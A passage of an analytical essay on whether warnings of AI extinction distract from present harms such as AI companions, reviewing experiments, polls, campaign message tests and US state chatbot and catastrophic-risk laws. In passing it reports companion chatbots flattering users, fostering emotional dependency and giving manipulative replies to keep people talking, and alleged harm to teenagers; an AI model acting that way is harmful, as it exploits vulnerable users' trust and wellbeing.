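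Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which is the result expected under the distraction hypothesis. Its p-value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 afterwards, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. It would be a mistake to treat this as proof that nothing happened, because the same fall would have counted as significant at 0.049.

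The June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, did not reproduce the fall. The impact of present harms rose by 0.11 points, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. That p-value puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.15 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. The experiment could therefore have missed a fall of up to about 0.18 points.

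So the June result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points, equivalent to 18 people in 100 rating present harms one point lower. It is compatible with a smaller fall, no change, or a rise of up to 0.40 points.

Keeping only the June result, however, would be too generous. The two results differ by 0.53 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred pairs of experiments. The gap may be due to the participants, since half of those in May were British, or to the task. In May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in June everyone rated all of them. Neither explanation is obviously right. Averaging the two experiments gives a change of about −0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.05. The headlines may therefore have made present harms seem slightly less serious, by about a third of a point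 at most.

This could plausibly happen without anyone becoming distracted. The people who rated present harms as less serious in May also rated them as more likely, by 0.36 points, although that rise could well be due to chance. Biased loan decisions may seem minor compared with the end of humanity, while a reader who has just been thinking about AI going wrong finds it easier to imagine other ways it could go wrong.

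The article's title is worded more strongly than its results section, which concludes only that there is no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The capability ratings help her case more. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, extra concern about extinction would have to displace other concerns about AI. On the 1-to-10 scale in June, the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.31 points. Its perceived capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.14 points, with an interval from about −0.11 to +0.39. Taking the 0.31 at face value, the low end of that interval implies that the headlines displaced at most about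 a third as much concern as they created. On the 1-to-5 scale, both ratings rose in both experiments.

But the five headlines changed what people thought about extinction itself by only 0.31 points, so it isn't surprising that they had little effect on anything else.

### Worry, attention and priorities

People can pay less attention to a problem while worrying about it just as much. Something like this happened with climate change during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions, people thought climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, about the threat to their own families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the researchers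 also examined about 124 million British tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" more than halved, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. Sisco and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, and so distinguish a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention.

This makes it hard to use Hoes and Gilardi's ratings to dismiss the distraction hypothesis. Critics such as Ball and Mollick object to what people talk about, and a participant who gives bias an 8 out of 10 may not have thought about it for months. People can also rate one danger highly without rating another lower.

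People give preventing extinction a much lower priority when they have to rank it against other issues. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction, from any cause, should be society's very highest priority. Almost 63% agreed. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, they put reducing this risk sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

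Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 participants to think first about a threat to a city of a million people, which makes the death of all eight billion look worse by comparison. These participants became willing to put preventing extinction first when its probability was lower, at a median of 9.5% instead of 20%. But when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and homelessness, they chose almost exactly as the others did. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a message can change what people say about extinction and still may not take resources away from other problems.

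In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank dangers, to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, to give their views on AI policy. These measures come closer to priorities and action than ratings do, but the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Action may well need a separate test, because *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization.

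### What five headlines leave out

The control group read nothing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of being reminded that AI exists and can be dangerous. If any alarming news about AI raises concern about all its harms, that increase could hide a decrease caused specifically by the talk of extinction. A group that read dull news about AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

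Participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a newspaper reader in late 2026 might see warnings of extinction every week. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result. In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's political views (Velez, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Velez argues that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because people outside a study don't have to sit through an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Similarly, nobody outside a study has to read five headlines about extinction in a row. But Velez also notes that survey experiments can understate an effect, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot rather than one they have come to trust. Likewise, anonymous headlines rewritten by ChatGPT may well frighten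 people less than Geoffrey Hinton warning of extinction on the evening news.

The dates also matter because few participants in the three experiments, which took place between February and June 2024, could have heard of a child dying after months of talking to a companion. Garcia did not sue Character.AI until that October. The experiments also came before 2026, when employees of AI companies were publicly giving odds on human extinction.

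Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing the complaint as it was made in 2023. Their main examples of present harm are bias, misinformation and job losses, and the article's text does not mention companions or emotional dependence. An article that Gilardi had published with other colleagues the year before included deepfakes and environmental damage among the "immediate societal risks" of AI, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024).

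Concern about AI companions might respond differently to warnings of extinction. It could be more robust, because parents whose daughter talks to a chatbot every night don't need news coverage to remind them of the problem. Or it could be more fragile, because people may see a teenager's attachment to a chatbot as a private family matter, which is easy to set aside when someone warns of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about existential risks and present harms formed two separate clusters. Nobody knows whether answers about companions would fall into one of these clusters or form a third.

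### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent team appears to have published a replication by December 2026. In September, Freire and colleagues still described the question as contested. They contrasted Hoes and Gilardi's work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. That argument, however, concerns institutions rather than readers.

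In March 2026 Soares gave a stronger warning in a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the roughly hour-long event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had heard little about the subject before, it rose by about 12 percentage points.

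These people had chosen to attend, and 93% of them already thought that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and some may have raised their estimates to be polite, although the survey was anonymous. Still, the event evidently reached newcomers, so it could have helped answer the question here, but Kestin and Soares asked nothing about present harms. Asking how serious a problem chatbots are for lonely teenagers would have given the first hint of how listening to Soares for an hour affects concern about AI companions.

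Research on the pandemic offers the best model for a proper test. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022) set out three possibilities: a new crisis can reduce concern about an old one, increase it, or leave it unchanged. They asked Americans and Canadians to choose between pairs of Covid recovery packages whose contents varied at random. Adding popular climate measures raised support for a package by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada. In a separate survey that followed the same Canadians over time, people in places with more Covid cases did not become less concerned about climate change.

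The analogy with AI is encouraging for those who doubt the distraction hypothesis. But the choice between packages was easy in one important respect, because the researchers estimated the appeal of climate measures while holding everything else in the package constant, including its cost. People may be glad to have both climate measures and other policies, and still drop one when there isn't enough money.

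### An experiment about companions

A test of whether extinction warnings make people worry less about AI companions would need enough people to detect a small effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalized stories make distant policy risks feel closer, planned for 300 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 per group. If a third of them dropped out, as happened to Evensen and colleagues, researchers would have to start with about 2,400 per group. Five groups would require 12,000 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

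For eight weeks, participants would receive a short news bulletin twice a week. Every bulletin would have the same number of stories, but their subjects would depend on the group:

| Group | Half of the stories | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Warnings that AI could end humanity | Routine AI news, such as company results |
| Companions | Harms to people who confide in chatbots | Routine AI news |
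| Both | Warnings that AI could end humanity | Harms to people who confide in chatbots |
| Routine AI | Routine AI news | Routine AI news |
| No AI | Other science news | Other science news |

Comparing the extinction group with the group that read no AI news would show the full effect of the warnings, and comparing it with the routine AI group would show how much of that effect goes beyond reminding people of AI. The group that read about both extinction and companions is the closest to real life. If its members were less concerned about the harms of companions than people who read about companions and company results, the extinction warnings would be weakening the effect of the companion stories. The five groups could also show whether stories about companions make people less concerned about catastrophe.

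Researchers should repeat the three ratings from 2024 and add questions about companions, such as how likely it is that many teenagers will come to depend on chatbots. To measure attention, they could end each bulletin with a list of further articles and record which ones people opened. To measure action, they could give participants a few dollars to keep or to split among charities, and ask parents a month later whether they had talked to their children about chatbots.

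The most informative part would be a forced choice, in which participants divide 100 units of public money among four causes. Suppose the routine AI group gives 15 to controlling superintelligence, 20 to protecting people from harmful companions, 25 to AI bias and job losses, and 40 to healthcare. If the extinction group gives superintelligence 25, the extra ten units have to come from somewhere, so what matters is which causes lose money. If healthcare drops to 30 and companions stay at 20, the warnings haven't reduced support for protecting people from companions. If companions drop to 10, Pataranutaporn and Mahari were right to worry. The list therefore has to include a cause that has nothing to do with AI.

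The researchers should also decide beforehand the largest drop in concern about present harms that they would ignore, perhaps two points out of 100. To report that warnings don't meaningfully distract people, they would then need the whole confidence interval to lie above −2. That would avoid the argument over whether a p-value of 0.051 counts as a result.

The researchers should ask all participants to divide the money again three months after the last bulletin. A loss that had disappeared by then would matter much less than one that lasted, unless new warnings kept arriving, as they have through most of 2026.

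## How does each framing shape the public's view of technology?

Most Americans now worry that AI could threaten human survival, and most also worry about its effect on relationships. The choice of framing therefore mainly affects how people picture AI, whom they hold responsible, and how willing they are to act. When campaigners tested that willingness, warnings about children appealed to people far more than warnings about extinction.

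### An agent or a product?

People who warn of catastrophe usually describe AI as an agent that could pursue its own aims and resist being switched off. If that is the danger, the people best placed to deal with it are scientists who understand such systems and governments that can agree to stop building them. On this view, ordinary people can do little except support the right politicians. The public seems to accept that scientists and governments should take the lead. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how superhuman AI develops, the top choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth.

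People who warn about AI companions more often describe a product. A Virginia state document, *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, attributes the risks to the underlying language models and to design features such as sycophancy, whether a company markets its chatbot as a friend or as a general assistant. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* groups companions with social media and games with addictive features. Many more people can act on warnings about a product. A parent can check a child's phone, a school can teach pupils how chatbots work, and a court can order a company to pay damages.

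The contrast has exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares blame competition among companies as well as the machine, and some warnings about companions resemble a horror film. In *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Tutor and Dorsey (2025) wrote, "Something in your home may be talking to your child". The companion sounds like an intruder, so a reader could easily forget that somebody designed it.

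People already tend to overlook a technology's designers. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, each based on a real type of failure. Participants widely recognized failures they could see in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began with developers' decisions, such as how a company collects its data. In the same way, a father who finds a disturbing message on his daughter's phone does not see the company's decision to train the chatbot to keep her talking.

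### Does human-like language change people's minds?

Critics of phrases like "gone rogue" fear that such language leads people to blame the machine and excuse the company. Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University tested this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026. They recruited 900 Americans and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test.

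Four groups each read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, two about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each subject, one group's articles described the technology in human terms and the other's did not. In one article, for example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The plain articles on recommendation systems also described companies as using algorithms to influence people, while the human-like versions described the systems themselves as influencing people.

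Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, whether testing could make it safe, and whether it was good for society. A fifth group answered the same questions but read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, three articles about catastrophic dangers.

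The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the language makes no difference as if it makes one.

| Subject of the questions | Human-like or plain language, language models only | Human-like or plain language, both technologies | Before and after the Doomsday packet |
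|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility | Favours no effect | Favours no effect | Favours no change |
| User's responsibility | Inconclusive | Favours no effect | Favours no change |
| The AI system's own responsibility | Inconclusive | Favours no effect | Inconclusive |
| People losing control of AI | Inconclusive | Favours no effect | Inconclusive |
| AI matching or replacing people at work | Favours no effect | Favours no effect | Favours no change |
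| Whether testing can make AI safe | Favours no effect | Favours no effect | Less confident |
| AI's effect on society | Favours no effect | Favours no effect | More negative |

Human-like language seems to matter much less than its critics feared, at least after one sitting. Even naming the companies did not lead people to hold developers more responsible. But for language models, the technology behind AI companions, the results on losing control and on the system's own responsibility were inconclusive. Sessions averaging 38 minutes also can't show what years of such language might do.

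The Doomsday packet had a much clearer effect. After reading it, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The second result is less secure, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading and had no comparison group for this packet. Strikingly, though, readers showed no sign of changing their minds about how much responsibility AI's developers bear.

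### Fear, hope and a single victim

A warning about catastrophe can be less bleak than the Doomsday packet. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to read either no article or one of three about catastrophic risk from AI. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

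The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article's effect was slightly larger, apparently because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that it used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

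Warnings about companions have a different advantage because they can describe a particular victim, while campaigners against superintelligence have none to describe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, but stories about one identifiable victim did so more than stories based on statistics.

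### Which warnings would make people act?

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

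The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person saw a given message about three times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. A score of zero means they picked it as most and least compelling about equally often.

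This avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which people can give everything high marks. But the scores are only relative. Suppose everyone would rate a message about jobs 9 out of 10, one about children 8, one about weapons 7 and one about extinction 6. Whenever those four appeared together, everyone would pick jobs as best and extinction as worst, so extinction would get the lowest possible score even though everyone found it fairly compelling.

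In the test, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-scoring theme "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children were also the most consistent, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Participants cared about jobs too, but rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore be better at getting people's attention than at getting them to contact a politician.

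Mental health also scored poorly, which suggests that a present harm does not always move people more than a distant one. Most of the low score came from one message, in which the speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, still well below the average for the children theme. The harms of AI companions fall under both themes, so a campaign about a thirteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot might do much better than one about a divorced fifty-year-old man who does the same.

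Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In it, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried about their child befriending an AI and 69% about their child having a romance with one. Yet AI itself had low *salience*, or importance relative to other issues. People ranked it well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

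The same paper reports that around 60% of respondents in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as were concerned about relationships. The big difference appears only when people have to choose the message most likely to make them act.

Search data are consistent with this. Worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when newspapers reported the deaths of the Belgian man, Sewell and Adam respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero, even after the 2023 extinction statement, until they rose in August 2025. This is suggestive, but Google publishes only relative figures, and new European Union rules on general-purpose AI models also took effect that month. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that searches are volatile and may not lead to lasting action.

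### Is it candid to use one worry to build support for another?

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want governments to regulate catastrophic risk. They say warnings of "mortal danger" moved them, among others, to act. They propose that campaigners first engage people on jobs, mental health and relationships, then turn that concern into laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

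Their aims don't invalidate the message test, since anyone could repeat it and its result was unflattering to their cause. People with different motives often support the same law, and a mother who signs a petition for independent testing of chatbots gets that testing if the petition succeeds.

But Megan Garcia's interests and the campaigners' could diverge. Garcia has called for age limits, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues list age restrictions on chatbots among the "shallow interventions" at which a campaign might stall. If campaigners used Garcia's story to win support and then gave up age limits in exchange for audits of the most advanced models, they would have misled the people who signed because of her son.

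People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a tendency known as the *availability heuristic*. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this leads people to think deaths like Adam Raine's are more common than they may be, but still recommend such stories as a way to raise the salience of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign can fairly tell a true story, but a candid one would also correct the false impression the story leaves.

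Campaigners could solve most of this by stating both aims on the petition. They would probably lose few signatures, because most people share both worries.

### Why do so many worry and so few act?

The low score for existential risk looks puzzling beside the polls of autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. It also found that 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

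Americans were already uneasy about AI's speed in February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. A YouGov poll (2026) from around the start of June found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The percentages depend on how the survey question is worded. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In one of the surveys, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so the wording doesn't explain the generally negative mood.

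People who think AI is moving too fast aren't necessarily worried about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that concern about AI's speed had grown by December, and that young adults drove a rise in worry about the environment and education. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) says people in the same survey were especially wary of AI's effects on the news and human relationships.

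People can tell a poll that they are very concerned about twenty things at once without giving anything up. But signing a petition or going to a meeting takes time they could spend on something else, and most people have problems that feel closer. Coleman and colleagues found much the same when Americans ranked eight issues and put the risk of extinction sixth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they are extrapolating from other subjects and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

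The third explanation has some indirect support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. On average, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety first than rules that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among those who expected AI to affect them personally. That fits the idea that people act on what affects their own lives, but the link is a correlation, and the scenarios concerned work, policing and war rather than companions.

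A less psychological explanation is that people don't know what to do. A mother who worries about her son's chatbot can talk to him or delete the app. If she worries about superintelligence, she can write to a politician, who may not know how to control it either. In Johanna's experiment, support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought it would work, so campaigners might win more support by explaining a remedy than by describing the danger again.

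The message test may also be out of date, since it took place in October 2025, almost a year before employees of AI companies began publicly giving odds on human extinction. Since 2023, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A warning about extinction might now do better with liberals than it did in the test, but campaigners who want support from both parties may still be better off talking about children.

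### Fatalism and fascination

Critics of the long-horizon framing fear that people will give up if they hear that superintelligence is coming and may kill everyone. There is little sign of this in surveys. Most of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Even so, nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that it was safe. The institute campaigns for this kind of policy, so its choice of questions may have raised these figures. But Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign for such policies, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

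Johanna also found that people who read the frightening article were more likely than those who read nothing to say they would look for more information or discuss the risks with someone. All these results concern what people say they want or intend. Someone could say in a survey that they support a pause and still be too discouraged to campaign for one, and that would match the low score for existential risk in the Seismic test.

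Another criticism is that warnings of catastrophe make AI fascinating by suggesting that it is powerful enough to end the world. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. But people who read the Doomsday packet did not become more convinced that AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other workers, and their view of its effect on society got worse. The warnings therefore seem to make ordinary readers warier of AI, rather than more impressed by it. Investors and ministers may react differently, because hearing that a technology could dominate the world may lead them to try to own it before somebody else does.

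Fear of AI's future doesn't seem to put people off using it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do. A comparison of countries can't show whether the same individuals both use and fear AI, but the pattern would be surprising if everyday use reliably reassured people.

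### Is concern about companions a moral panic?

A *moral panic* is public alarm, often about young people, that is out of proportion to the danger. In August 2026 Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned that policymakers were heading for one over chatbots. Ambrose argued that legislators react to every new technology by trying to "protect the children", and that fears about chatbots repeat earlier ones about television, video games and social media.

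Ambrose objects in particular to the words "addiction" and "sycophancy". Research does not support calling chatbots addictive, and comparisons with cigarettes are misleading, because every cigarette is harmful while chatbots vary. A law against sycophancy would be hard to apply, because a reply that one user finds polite may seem like flattery to another. Users also prefer flattering models, and Anthropic has found that only 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic.

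The point about addiction is good, because researchers have found signs of emotional dependence in some users but nothing comparable to the evidence on tobacco. The argument about flattery is much weaker, because people often prefer things that are bad for them, as the participants in Myra Cheng's experiments did. An average of 9% is also a poor guide to what happens in long conversations with a lonely teenager.

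Some warnings do deserve to be called panic. Tutor and Dorsey write that researchers say companions worsen loneliness, but they don't mention that trials have had mixed results or that a session with a companion can bring short-term relief. A parent who read only their article would think researchers had settled the question.

One reply is that the alarm over social media was justified. After Babel, a newsletter run by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, argues that parents, legislators and courts let companies experiment on children with social media, and that enthusiasm for a technology's early benefits can blind people to lasting harm. It also argues that businesses built on maximizing engagement cause widespread addiction. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers, so the precedent is inconclusive. But companies that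 profit from long conversations have a reason to prolong them, and De Freitas found that some companion apps do so with manipulative replies when users say goodbye.

Earlier false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence about companions, but they can't show that this alarm is false, and Ambrose doesn't claim that they do. The same report recommends parental controls, more research and better handling of conversations about suicide. It also accepts that some children have killed themselves partly because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, a conclusion no court has yet reached.

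## Have lawmakers, companies and funders neglected companion harms?

Researchers can't run an experiment on whether warnings of extinction distract parliaments, but they can examine what lawmakers, companies and foundations did. At the end of 2023 Grunewald, who works on AI governance, complained that people on both sides of the distraction dispute had made confident claims without checking the evidence. Grunewald, whose views were closer to those of people who fear extinction, examined policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and concluded that the warnings had probably not taken attention or money away from present harms.

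The main policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came after months of warnings about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four round tables on risks were about catastrophic ones, which Grunewald counted as weak evidence that these risks were crowding out present harms. A list of topics can show that officials had not forgotten present harms, but not whether they would have written stronger rules if nobody had mentioned extinction. Including a harm in the order did not guarantee lasting action either, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

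Grunewald built a statistical model of Google search data from January 2022 onwards. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Grunewald named only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. One big news story about a chatbot could make that assumption false, and Grunewald admitted the model was inaccurate.

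Prominent critics of AI extinction warnings, such as Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster while those warnings were in the news. This suggests the debate brought them a larger audience, though people could follow Bender for the arguments about extinction and learn very little about wrongful arrests.

Grants provide more concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Its support for Alex Hanna's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower decline.

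Grunewald counted nothing to do with AI companions. In 2023 there was little to count, at least in American law.

### Twelve states and three

Italy acted first, in February 2023, weeks before the pause letter. Its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority later fined the company €5 million. In May 2025, New York passed what was probably the first American law written for AI companions, as part of its budget. That was seven months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and four months before any state had a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

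The main American laws since then fall into two groups:

| Law | Signed | What companies must do | How the state enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companions and chatbots** | | | |
| New York's first companion law | May 2025 | Remind users that they are talking to a machine, and respond to signs of suicidal thinking | Fines of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | The same, with extra protections for children | Injured users can sue |
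| California's child-safety chatbot law | September 2026 | Assess risks to children every year and publish the results | Independent audits |
| New York S 9051 | October 2026 | Keep twelve kinds of feature away from children | Fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| **Catastrophic risk** | | | |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
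| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for reports | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Much the same | Independent audits from 2028 |

More states have passed laws on chatbot safety than on catastrophic AI risk. Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026, in *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and later counted nearly 126 in 37 states, in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. By July, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Illinois was only the third state with a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.

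The gap of twelve to three exaggerates the difference in effect. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a few large states can regulate all of them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois one and described it as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few states set the standard for the whole country. Many of the chatbot laws also resemble one another. Still, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that state lawmakers have neglected chatbots.

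The catastrophe laws mostly require a company to write and publish its own safety plan and report serious incidents, while the companion laws increasingly regulate the product itself. California's fairly mild SB 243 requires reminders that the user isn't talking to a person, every three hours for children, and referrals to a crisis service, according to Governing, a magazine on state and local government. New York's S 9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 a company may not offer a child a chatbot that pretends to be human or builds emotional dependency. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, adds that the ban covers flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions. The law closely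 matches Turkle's complaint that a chatbot deceives people by claiming to be somebody.

Forty violations at $25,000 each would add up to $1 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act, and a popular app could reach forty in an evening. But New York may find the violations hard to prove. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the twelve categories are vague, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, some definitions of flattery would include a chatbot congratulating a girl on her exam results.

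### Why a child's death is not a catastrophe in law

SB 53's threshold is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine died at different times and places, so each death would be a separate incident even if a court found that one chatbot had caused all three.

Even a single incident with a hundred victims would count only if the model had given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, had carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or had escaped the control of its developer or user. A companion that sympathizes with a teenager's wish to die does not obviously do any of these things.

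Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. Adam's parents instead accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT carry on while it ran on the company's computers under the company's monitoring.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, two weeks after SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk. Read alone, SB 53 could give the wrong impression that California had decided children's deaths were too small a harm to matter. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores carried both the RAISE Act and S 9051, which apply from the same day.

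### Who is left out?

The new laws mostly protect children. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* said youth protection would affect the industry most because it is "resonating most with people". The laws do much less for adults, such as the widower who stays up late with Replika or those whose attachment grew in Hannah Rose Kirk's trials.

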